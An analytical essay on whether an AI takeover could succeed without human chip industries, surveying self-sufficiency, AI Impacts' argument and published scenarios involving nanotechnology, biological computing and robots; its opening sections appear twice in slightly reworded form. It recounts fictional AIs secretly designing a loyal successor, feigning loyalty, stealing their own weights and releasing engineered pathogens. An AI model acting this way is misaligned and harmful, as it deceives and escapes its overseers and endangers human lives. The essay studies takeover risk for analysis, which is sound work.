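# Could an AI do without chip factories? Nanotechnology and biological computers in arguments about AI takeover

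## What would an AI need to outlast the people who make its chips?

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Any takeover scenario has to account for the fact that today's AI systems run on chips that wear out, and only a worldwide industry staffed by people can make new ones. An AI that removed humanity while this remained true would lose the means to keep itself running. Some writers on AI risk answer that a sufficiently advanced AI could make its computers another way, with molecular machines, living cells, or devices the size of bacteria. Critics take such proposals as a sign that the whole case for worrying about takeover is speculative. Judging between these views requires knowing what an AI would need to survive without people, and how much of that the proposals would supply.

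### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found arguments over whether companies had already built "artificial general intelligence" too vague to be worth having. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a more concrete milestone, a set of AI systems and physical infrastructure that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that build and repair those industries.

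Whether AIs meet the definition depends on what has actually been deployed. Suppose AIs could run every power station in the world, but people still did the work. If the people died, the AIs might not manage to build the robots they needed before the power failed, in which case they would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is only a small problem for the definition, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to hand over each task about as soon as a machine can do it.

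The AIs would also have to repair and eventually replace everything that sustains them, and then grow. For a while they could fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but those improvements would run out, and further growth would take more mines, chips, buildings and power stations. Cotra adds long-run demands such as finding new raw materials and surviving geomagnetic storms. A takeover story can work with less at first, because the AI only has to keep its existing machines running until it can expand.

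Weaker milestones can be defined by how many humans the AIs would still need, and by whether those humans would need rare skills or could simply follow instructions. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about this between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them. They disagree about how soon the number could reach zero. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

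### Takeover can leave people alive

Takeover and human extinction are separate events, and AIs may need their own chip supply only to survive the second. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could hold firm control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical work. But if AIs killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would not survive either.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that human extinction would follow in about a quarter of AI takeovers. He counts as takeover any outcome in which misaligned AIs (AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions) seize effectively all power, other than by honest trade with humans. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the breakdown of his estimate is more useful here than the total. About 15 percentage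 points come from industrial expansion, in which AIs that already hold power build so much that the Earth becomes uninhabitable for people. An AI with that much industry would already be able to make its own chips. Only about 5 points come from killing during the takeover, when an AI might still need people to make them. Greenblatt notes that an AI might hold back from killing people at that stage because human allies could be useful for a transitional period.

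### How the world makes a chip

The chip supply chain begins at a few specialised mines, which yield quartz pure enough for semiconductors. Manufacturers turn this into silicon wafers, the thin discs that carry the circuits. SEMI (2026), an industry body, reported worldwide shipments of 3,573 million square inches of wafer in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2.3 square kilometres.

The next step, and the central one, is lithography, in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto the wafer with light or electron beams. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which no lamp can produce. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the Dutch company's machines fire a laser at tiny droplets of tin travelling through a near vacuum, turning each into a ball of plasma that gives off a burst of this light. Mirrors with more than 100 layers then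 collect it. Current commercial machines repeat this 60,000 times a second. The first prototype, in 2010, delivered one watt of such light, and the company needed eight more years to reach the 250 watts at which chipmakers could begin volume production. ASML says it buys about 80% of its materials from suppliers, and its *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, more than 44,000 employees and 535 systems sold in the year.

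The machines go into fabs, the factories that make chips. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, says Taiwan has over 78% of the world's foundry market, the business of manufacturing chips that other firms design. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and the book promotes partnership with the island, so he has an interest in a high figure. The figure also leaves out much of the memory industry, where he describes South Korea as dominant in the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* gives older numbers for individual plants, including fabs with upwards of 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water and one that drew 55 to 65 megawatts.

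After chips leave the fab, packaging firms enclose them and connect them so that they can go into servers. LaRocca (2026), writing for the American chip industry's trade association in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, counts more than 4,500 packaged chips in one AI server rack, including processors, memory and analogue parts. An AI that could make only processors would still need the other kinds of chips to fill a rack.

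Chipmaking machines need constant attention. ASML keeps engineers on call around the clock, who fix about 95% of problems locally and send the rest to a regional network of specialists. The company already uses AI to predict failures and is developing AI agents to trace their causes, but it says that its extreme ultraviolet systems "still rely heavily on human expertise". Much of that expertise is tacit, held by experienced people and never fully written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs, though he admits he knows too little about the industry to have a strong view. Cotra replies that by the time of a takeover, AI companies will have trained their systems on exactly these tasks because doing so is profitable, or that the systems will learn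 quickly enough by trial and error.

### Why killing everyone early would be suicide

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argued that humanity and an AI could both lose a conflict. It was responding to a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn of extinction from AI, who held that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that if this happened to a society like the present one, power stations would lose their operators and the grid would lose its supply of spare parts. The specialised processors that run AI, known as GPUs, last about five to seven years by its estimate, and the people who knew how to make more would be dead.

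At the estimated chip life of five to seven years, an AI whose processors were of evenly mixed ages would have to replace between a seventh and a fifth of them each year to maintain its computing capacity. Without replacements, that capacity would decline slowly, so the AI would have some years to rebuild the industry, provided that the power stayed on. Whether it would stake its existence on rebuilding in time depends on how sure it could be of success.

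AI Impacts thinks that without practice, an AI could not be sure enough of its ability to run the entire supply chain. It might work out how from first principles, but until it had tried, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Better robots would not remove that risk, since most people have good hands and still take years to learn a trade. If the AI practised first, people could notice. It looks much easier to spot an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid than to spot one lying about its goals.

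This last point seems to me the weakest in the argument, because it assumes that the practice would have to be secret.

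## What would an AI need to outlast the people who make its chips?

In a hypothetical AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Every version of this scenario faces the same problem: today's AI runs on chips that wear out, and only a worldwide industry staffed by people can make new ones. An AI that removed humanity while this remained true would lose its means of survival. Some writers on AI risk answer that a sufficiently advanced AI could make its computers another way, with molecular machines, living cells, or devices the size of bacteria. Critics take such proposals as a sign that the whole case for worrying about takeover is speculative. To judge between them, we need to know what an AI would need to survive without people and how much of that the proposals would supply.

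### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term she found too vague to be worth arguing over. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines it as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that build and repair those industries.

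Whether AIs meet the definition depends on what is actually in place. Suppose AIs could run every power station in the world, but people still ran the stations. If the people died, the AIs might not be able to build the robots they needed before the power failed, so they would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this dependence on deployment is not a problem for the definition, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to hand over each task about as soon as a machine can do it.

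To outlast the people who make their chips, AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that sustains them, and then grow. For a while they could run more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but those improvements would run out, and further growth would require more mines, chips, buildings and power stations. Cotra adds long-run requirements such as finding new raw materials and surviving geomagnetic storms. A takeover scenario requires less at the outset, because the AI only has to keep its existing machines running until it can expand.

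Before AIs can do without humans entirely, they could pass weaker milestones, defined by how many people they still need and whether those people need rare skills or could simply follow instructions. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate on this between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Neither had a count, and Cotra said she would like somebody to map the whole chain. She thinks it more likely than not that the number of people needed could reach zero within ten years, while Lee gives that less than a 10% chance within twenty.

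### Takeover can leave people alive

AI takeover and human extinction are separate events, and the need for chips affects them differently. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical work. But if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would not survive either.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that human extinction would follow about a quarter of AI takeovers. He counts as takeover any outcome in which misaligned AIs (AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions) seize effectively all power, other than by trade with humans in which the AIs largely keep their side. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the breakdown of that quarter is of more interest here than the total. About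 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion, in which AIs that already hold power build so much that people can no longer live on the Earth. AIs with that much industry would have long since solved their supply problem. Only about 5 points come from killing in the course of the takeover itself, when AIs might still need people to make their chips. Greenblatt notes a reason against such early killing, which is that an AI might find human allies useful for a transitional period.

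### How the world makes a chip

The chip supply chain begins at specialised mines that produce quartz pure enough for semiconductors. Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon wafers, the thin discs that carry the circuits. SEMI (2026), an industry body, reported worldwide shipments of 3,573 million square inches of wafers in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2.3 square kilometres.

The next and central step is lithography, in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto the wafer with light or electron beams. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which no lamp can produce. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes how the Dutch company's machines make it. A laser fires at tiny droplets of tin travelling through a near vacuum and turns each into a ball of plasma that emits the light. Current commercial machines do this 60,000 times a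 second. Mirrors with more than 100 precisely engineered layers then guide the light. The first prototype, in 2010, delivered one watt, and the company needed eight more years to reach the 250 watts at which chipmakers could begin volume production. ASML buys about 80% of its materials from other companies, and its *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, more than 44,000 employees and 535 systems sold in the year.

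The machines go into fabs, the factories that make chips. Tung (2026) writes in *Taiwan at the Core* that Taiwan has over 78% of the world's foundry market, the business of manufacturing chips that other firms have designed. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and the book promotes partnership with the island, so he has an interest in a high figure. The figure also leaves out much of the memory industry, where he describes South Korea as dominant in the high-bandwidth memory that AI systems use. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* gives older figures for individual fabs, including some with upwards of 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water and one that drew 55 to 65 megawatts.

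After chips leave the fab, packaging firms enclose and connect them so that they can go into servers. LaRocca (2026), writing for the American chip industry's trade association in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, counts more than 4,500 packaged chips in one AI server rack. AI hardware depends on memory and analogue parts as well as processors, so an AI that could make only processors would still be unable to fill a rack.

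All of this needs constant attention. ASML keeps engineers on call around the clock, and each shift hands its list of faults to the next. They fix about 95% of problems locally, and the rest go to a regional support network. The company already uses AI to predict failures and is developing AI agents to trace their causes, but it concedes that its extreme ultraviolet systems "still rely heavily on human expertise". Much expertise of this kind is tacit, meaning that experienced people have it but nobody has fully written it down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. He says he knows too little about the industry to have a strong view. Cotra replies that AI companies will by then have trained their systems on exactly these tasks, because doing so is profitable,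 or that the systems will learn quickly enough by trial and error.

### Why killing everyone early would be suicide

The most direct argument that an AI would still need people comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn of extinction from AI, who wrote in a 2022 essay that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone in a society like the present one died at once, power stations would have no operators and the grid would lose its supply of spare parts. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the processors that run most AI, last about five to seven years, and nobody who knew how to make more would be left.

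By that estimate, an AI whose processors were of evenly mixed ages would have to replace between a seventh and a fifth of them every year to maintain its computing capacity. Without replacements, its capacity would decline gradually, so if the power stayed on, the AI would have some years to rebuild the industry. Whether it would risk its existence on rebuilding it depends on how sure it could be of success.

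AI Impacts thinks an AI would need practice before it could be sure enough of running the entire chip supply chain itself. It might work out how to do this on its own, but until it tried, it would be relying on untested skills. Better robots would not remove that risk, since most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. People could also notice the AI practising, because it looks much easier to spot an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid than to spot one lying about its goals.

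The point about detection holds only if the AI has to practice in secret. If chipmakers automate their fabs to save money, as Cotra expects, an AI could openly acquire every skill it needs while working for them. AI Impacts also considers an AI that coerces or persuades the skilled workers, and doubts that it could win over so many people in so many countries. That doubt is reasonable for an AI still plotting its takeover, but much weaker for one that already controls governments and companies, because most engineers would keep going to work whoever gave the orders.

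AI Impacts also considers an AI that does not care whether it survives. Such an AI probably has no long-term goals, and so has less reason to seize the world. But it could still cause a disaster, and its dependence on people would not protect them. When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), one reader described a system that plays the part of an evil AI without thinking ahead. It seizes data centres and power supplies, causes a disaster, and later has no one left to maintain it.

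Other readers there objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have secured its independence already, or would foresee such an obvious mistake. This is partly right, but it assumes that the AI can become independent, which is the point in question. AI Impacts has shown that an AI that means to survive needs a working source of new computers before the last person able to make them dies. Anyone describing an extinction scenario therefore has to explain who or what would make new chips.

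### Three kinds of answer

Robots might make an AI's chips in ordinary chip factories. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, says today's best robots could weld and build if controlled by superintelligences, hypothetical AIs far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. As an intermediate step, he imagines superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through each task by phone.

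An AI could instead keep some of those workers on the job. Lee grants that an AI could in theory run a whole society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its orders, and that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts, though, that people would put up with it. In the *Transcript* of his follow-up Q&A on the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky objects that an AI thinking thousands of times faster than people would find human hands very slow and would want faster infrastructure of its own. That gives the AI a motive to replace its workers eventually, but it does not show that the AI could do without them at the start.

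The remaining answer is for the AI to run on a different kind of computer. A computing substrate is the physical material in which a computation runs, such as silicon. Non-lithographic computing uses a substrate that is grown, assembled or built molecule by molecule, without a lithography machine. Molecular nanotechnology would use molecular machines to build products, including copies of themselves, with control over where each atom goes, and one of those products could be a computer. Biological computing uses living cells or tissue, such as cultured neurons. Cotra speculates that the code of AIs might one day run inside machines the size of bacteria. These categories are loose, since an engineered cell might count as both a biological computer and a bacteria-sized machine, and Cotra speaks of a range of small, self-copying, "semi-biological" things that might come out of laboratory research.

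### Weapon, factory and computer

Stories of AI takeover often include one of these technologies without saying whether it serves as a weapon, a factory or a computer. A weapon kills people or leaves them unable to resist, a factory makes things, including spare parts and more factories, and a computer runs the AI. A technology's ability to do one of these jobs is no evidence that it can do another. An engineered virus might be a deadly weapon, but the AI that released it would still have the same ageing chips and fewer people to replace them. Cultured neurons would be a computer, if they could run an AI at all, but something would still have to grow them, feed them and keep them warm. Nanotechnology of the kind its proponents describe would be a factory, which the AI could use to make weapons, unfamiliar computers or ordinary silicon chips. Only the self-copying machine that contains the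 AI's code would be both a factory and a computer.

A new kind of computer would help answer AI Impacts' objection about chip factories only if it were easier to make than chips, for example if a vat of cells could replace the mines, the wafer plants and the tin droplets used in lithography. An AI that could run the existing supply chain with robots would not need a new kind of computer.

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives an example in which familiar technologies fill all these roles. It attributes to Yudkowsky a scenario in which microscopic self-copying robots supply the AI's industry, then describes an alternative without them. In the alternative, the AI takes over a country, builds a robotic infrastructure there, releases biological weapons, and continues to run on ordinary chips.

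## Which takeover scenarios include a new kind of computer, and at what point?

Writers on AI risk have published takeover scenarios detailed enough to show what the AI runs on and whether that changes. Five texts from 2022 to 2026 cover the range of these scenarios. *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. It is the essay AI Impacts was responding to. Holden Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) on his blog, Cold Takes. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a month-by-month story with two endings, in one of which everyone dies. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tell another extinction story in the middle of their 2025 book, which SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells chapter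 by chapter. The latest text is Cotra's 2026 essay defining self-sufficient AI, which includes a short sketch of how such AIs would grow.

The table sorts the technologies in each text by the job they do and by when they appear.

| Text | Technology | Job | When it appears | Does the author call it necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky for MIRI, 2022 | Nanofactory made from proteins | Factory | Before the takeover | No, it is a "lower-bound" example |
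| | Diamondoid bacteria | Weapon | During | No, they belong to the same example |
| Karnofsky in Cold Takes, 2022 | Bought, rented or hacked servers | Computer, of the existing kind | Before and during | The AIs need some safe servers, but could get them in several ways |
| | Robots and biological weapons | Factory and weapon | Before and during | No, they are options among others |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Robot factories | Factory | Before | No, the authors explored other scenarios |
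| | Biological weapons and drones | Weapon | During | No, as above |
| | Algae-like industry | Factory | "Eventually", in a side note | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Engineered virus | Weapon | During | No, the details are illustrations |
| | Humanoid robots | Factory labour | During | No, as above |
| | Molecular factories | Factory | After the AI has control | No, as above |
| | Quantum computers | Computer, of a new kind | After the molecular factories | No, as above |
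| Cotra, 2026 | Chip industry run by robots | Factory | Before AIs could survive human extinction | Only if AIs still use hardware like today's |
| | Bacteria-like machines | Factory and computer in one | "Eventually", after growth on chips | No |

Writers choose which technologies to include for reasons besides likelihood. They might leave one out because it sounds like science fiction, or include one because it makes a point vividly. The table is therefore evidence against the claim that published scenarios depend on exotic computers, but it cannot establish what a real AI would build. The five texts are also not independent. Yudkowsky contributed to two of them, Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by Cotra, and Cotra cites AI 2027 as an example. If this group of writers has a blind spot about hardware, it probably affects all five texts.

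### A factory and a weapon

In the second item of a numbered list in the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a moderately wide channel for affecting the world would have no difficulty reaching "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Chip factories are human infrastructure, so the claim bears directly on the problem that AI Impacts raised. His usual example is nanotechnology, because he thinks that detailed analysis has already identified feats it could achieve at a minimum, and that those feats are enough to support his claim.

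In the example, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a first-stage nanofactory, which builds the real nanomachinery. That machinery then builds what Yudkowsky calls diamondoid bacteria, tiny machines of stiff, diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. They might ride the jet stream around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer.

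The passage therefore describes a factory and a weapon, but no new computer. Yudkowsky mentions computers only to mock critics who used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. He does not say what the AI runs on after everybody is dead, or what keeps the electricity flowing. Machinery able to build diamondoid bacteria could probably also build computers, and his phrase about human infrastructure suggests that he had something like this in mind. But he does not explain this step, which is a large one because a machine that only has to copy itself and attack at a set time needs far less computing power than one that runs an advanced AI.

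A few items later, Yudkowsky describes nanomachines that destroy computers. He thinks that whoever first has a safe and powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His stock example is to have nanomachines find and burn all the world's GPUs. He does not recommend this, and uses it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be.

He calls the diamondoid story his "lower-bound model" of how an AI would kill everyone. Such a model is meant to show that at least this much is possible, not to predict how events will go. The next item in the essay supports that reading, because in it he lists several kinds of AI that would leave humanity no second try. They include an AI that could build a nanosystem, but also one that could handle people as if they were machinery and one that could hack enough machines to build something smarter than itself, which would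 need only existing computers. His opening claim still needs some route to independence from human industry, though, and nanotechnology is the only one he spells out in the passage.

### Takeover on ordinary servers

Karnofsky set out to show that the danger does not depend on such inventions. He begins with what he calls the standard argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In his summary, Bostrom's AI researches better AI, hacks software worldwide, manipulates people, amasses wealth, out-plans its opponents, and develops weapons that are cheap and quick to build yet strong enough to overpower any army. Karnofsky does not mention a new kind of computer, which could come in only as part of the research on better AI.

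His own argument assumes AIs no more capable than people but much more numerous. Adapting figures from Cotra's earlier report, he supposes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the AIs have earned any money to rent more hardware or found ways to use it more efficiently.

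People could still switch off the servers running these copies. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would acquire an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely operate servers and factories. It might be underground, and on paper it might belong to human allies whom the AIs had won over with money, threats or sincere promises. From there the AIs could develop biological weapons, use robots to build military equipment, and break into computers elsewhere.

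The headquarters grows by buying more property and computing power, which it can do only while somebody is making chips to sell. Karnofsky does not take the story further, and does not need to, because he counts it as a defeat for humanity if AIs enslave or forcibly contain people, as well as if they kill them. In some of the outcomes he has in mind, chipmakers could still be at work. He adds that *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, examines this general kind of scenario in more detail.

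The story in AI 2027 continues after the last human has died, and the AI is still using data centres. By late 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 are doing research at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why they do not have Agent-4 escape from its data centre, as AIs do in many earlier scenarios. They think the AI would lose more from somebody eventually noticing than it would gain from escaping, though they admit they could be wrong. As long as Agent-4 appears loyal, the company keeps giving it responsibility and hardware.

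In the scenario, America and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AIs plan new factories and instruct human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month. The robot economy at first depends on human mines and on goods from the ordinary economy, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to find its own supplies before it outgrows these sources. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to create a joint successor and design hardware to go with it. This hardware is the nearest thing to a new computer in the scenario, but it still consists of chips, which replace the old ones under international monitoring.

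In mid-2030, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then hunt down the survivors. By 2035, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. A summary on the AI 2027 site gives the same order of events, in which the AI builds enough robots, releases the weapon, then continues industrialising and launches self-copying probes into space.

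In a side note on how fast a robot economy could grow, Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, that some plants and insects double in weeks, and that bacteria reproduce in hours. They suggest that the robot economy might eventually look like a new kind of indigestible algae that doubles twice a day and spreads across the oceans. Other engineered species would convert the algae into useful products and feed them into floating factories. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this hypothetical economy would grow about ten thousand times faster than today's. It would be an enormous factory, but they do not propose running an AI on it.

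The authors add that they are "not particularly attached" to this scenario and explored many other branches while writing it. They chose to be concrete because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they simply asserted that a clever enough AI would find a way to win. This is a good reason to describe particular weapons and factories, but the absence of exotic computers from the scenario is not a forecast that there will be none.

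### Computers at the end of the story

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also runs on GPUs until its story is almost over. The most speculative part of its early computing is in the software, where a new training method lets it think better the more machines it has. The company that makes Sable tests it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, which the book compares to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". The passage is quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video retelling of the story. The video's makers dropped the method and had Sable run as many separate copies, partly to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

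Sable steals a copy of its own code and runs it on 2,000 GPUs outside the company's control, which puts it in the position that AI Impacts described. According to Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027 and reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Sable does not kill everyone, because it could not survive without people to maintain the data centres. Instead it engineers a virus that feels like a light cold and, a month later, causes an average of twelve kinds of cancer. According to SuperSummary, the purpose is to choose whom to save. Existing drugs treat only eight of the twelve cancers, so the world turns every GPU over to a smaller version of Sable, which can propose a personal cure after working on a patient's genome for an hour.

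Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories start producing humanoid robots, which take over the work as more people die. The virus is a weapon, but it eases Sable's supply problem mainly by making people build the replacement workforce themselves.

Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself, and it rapidly becomes a superintelligence. Its tools change only at this point. In about a week it develops "neo-ribosomes", nanometre-scale factories that can build structures stronger and more rigid than the proteins made by ribosomes in living cells. It uses them to make diamond-strength molecular machines that copy themselves from common elements in the air, perhaps as often as once an hour. It then builds quantum computers that run colder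 than space, and fusion reactors whose waste heat eventually boils the oceans. Sable no longer needs people at this stage, though some may still be alive.

The two retellings differ slightly on how Sable stops depending on people. In SuperSummary's version, the humanoid robots are already at work when the molecular machines arrive. In Alexander's, Sable either has enough automated factories and robots to keep itself running or invents nanotechnology, whichever happens first. In both, Sable becomes independent by gaining another source of labour and parts, and the quantum computers come later and are not needed for its independence.

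*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, lists the technologies of the final chapter. These include two kinds of computer: quantum computers, and minds the size of stars that would use a star's whole output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that each technology is speculative "in a sense", but think it much easier to predict that a superintelligence would come close to the physical limits than to predict how. They add that how close it would come does not matter, because the chapter is partly meant to give a sense of scale. In *Resources for Part II*, they defend the story as a whole by saying that it "isn't a prediction". Each choice may seem plausible alone, but after a few of them any particular path becomes very unlikely, and they base their argument on many paths leading to the same outcome.

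That defence works well for the quantum computers, since removing them would not change what happens to humanity. It works less well for the robots, because something has to do their job in any scenario where the AI outlives humanity. A critic who doubts that anything could do it is therefore objecting to more than a detail.

Alexander instead complains that the story is needlessly dramatic. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering sceptics from around 2005, who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to hand the economy to a misaligned AI. If he is right, the story includes the hacking and the virus so that Sable can gain a position that real companies would simply give it. Alexander worked on the rival scenario, so he is not neutral, but his complaint is a reminder that the contents of a takeover story depend on whom it is meant to convince.

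Cotra's bacteria-like machines come at a similarly late stage. By then her AIs have long been maintaining and expanding an ordinary chip industry, have learned to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and have advanced science far beyond what humans had achieved. Cotra suggests only at this point that the hardware would probably be unrecognisable, and that "perhaps eventually" the AIs' code will run "inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria". Such machines could copy themselves within hours from abundant elements like carbon and oxygen. She puts both "code" and "run" in quotation marks, and wonders whether "code" would still be the right word.

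This sentence is the only place in the five texts where the same device both runs the AI and reproduces itself, and Cotra gives no date for it. Her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI is about ordinary hardware. She illustrates it by imagining that a plague kills everyone in early 2036, and says that "our silicon descendants" could probably live on for centuries.

*The industrial explosion*, an essay on how fast AI could expand physical production, also places nanotechnology last. In the first stage, AIs direct human workers, which the essay estimates could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then replace the workers and copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, another kind of factory in which very small machines can build almost any structure physics allows.

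One text does put a new computer near the beginning of a takeover. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists reasons for thinking that an AI would need nanotechnology to kill everyone. Most of them concern its use as a weapon and a factory: it would stay hidden until the final strike, kill everyone at once, work without human help, and take only weeks to develop. But the essay also lists computing power greater than that of chips, as a route to superintelligence. The order is the opposite in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, where Sable becomes superintelligent on GPUs and only then invents molecular machines. An AI that needed the new computer to become superintelligent would have to design both the computer and the nanotechnology to build it without superintelligence.

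## How is nanotechnology supposed to replace the chip factory?

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example is the best-known account of how an AI could make things without human industry. In the MIRI essay it has four stages: proteins ordered from a laboratory, a first factory, stronger machinery, and diamond-like machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky added a fifth stage, making computers, in a later online discussion, while explaining why a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology in his argument. He suggested that a superintelligence could repurpose algae to build enough computing material to run on after everyone had died.

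| Stage | What exists in 2026 | What exists only on paper | What nobody has specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered proteins | Firms that make DNA and proteins to order; software that predicts protein shapes and helps to design new ones | Sets of proteins that assemble into a general-purpose factory | Which proteins would do it |
| First factory | Ribosomes in living cells; laboratory molecules that carry a cargo from one spot to another | Protein machines that place other molecules wherever a designer wants them | The factory's parts and products |
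| Stronger machinery | Microscope tips that push single atoms across a surface | Diamond-like gears, arms and tool tips | How soft protein machines would build the first stiff ones |
| Self-copying machines | Algae and bacteria | Diamond-like copiers that double every hour | A complete design, with its supply of materials and power |
| Computers | Silicon chips from fabs | A computer made of sliding diamond rods | How the copiers would build, connect, power and cool enough computers for an advanced AI |

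### From ordered proteins to computers

Buying proteins requires no new technology, but choosing which ones to buy is hard. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely decides what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, can predict the folded shape with high accuracy. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold 2's creators, designs proteins that do not occur in nature. But the AI in Yudkowsky's story has to design a whole set of proteins that assemble themselves in a liquid and then work as a factory, and knowing the shape of each protein does not guarantee that they will.

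The MIRI essay does not describe the parts of this first factory. In an older version of the story, Yudkowsky compared it to an artificial ribosome that takes instructions from outside. Ribosomes are the molecular machines in every living cell that read genetic instructions and link amino acids into proteins. They make only proteins, but some proteins go on to make other things. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of bone, where proteins made by ribosomes help to lay down calcium and phosphorus as hard crystal.

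Chemists have built small pieces of such a machine. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), Titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, describes a molecular arm made by a British team. Driven by changes in acidity, the arm picks up a cargo molecule, carries it to another site and releases it. It only moves one cargo between two sites, and does not take general instructions or build another arm.

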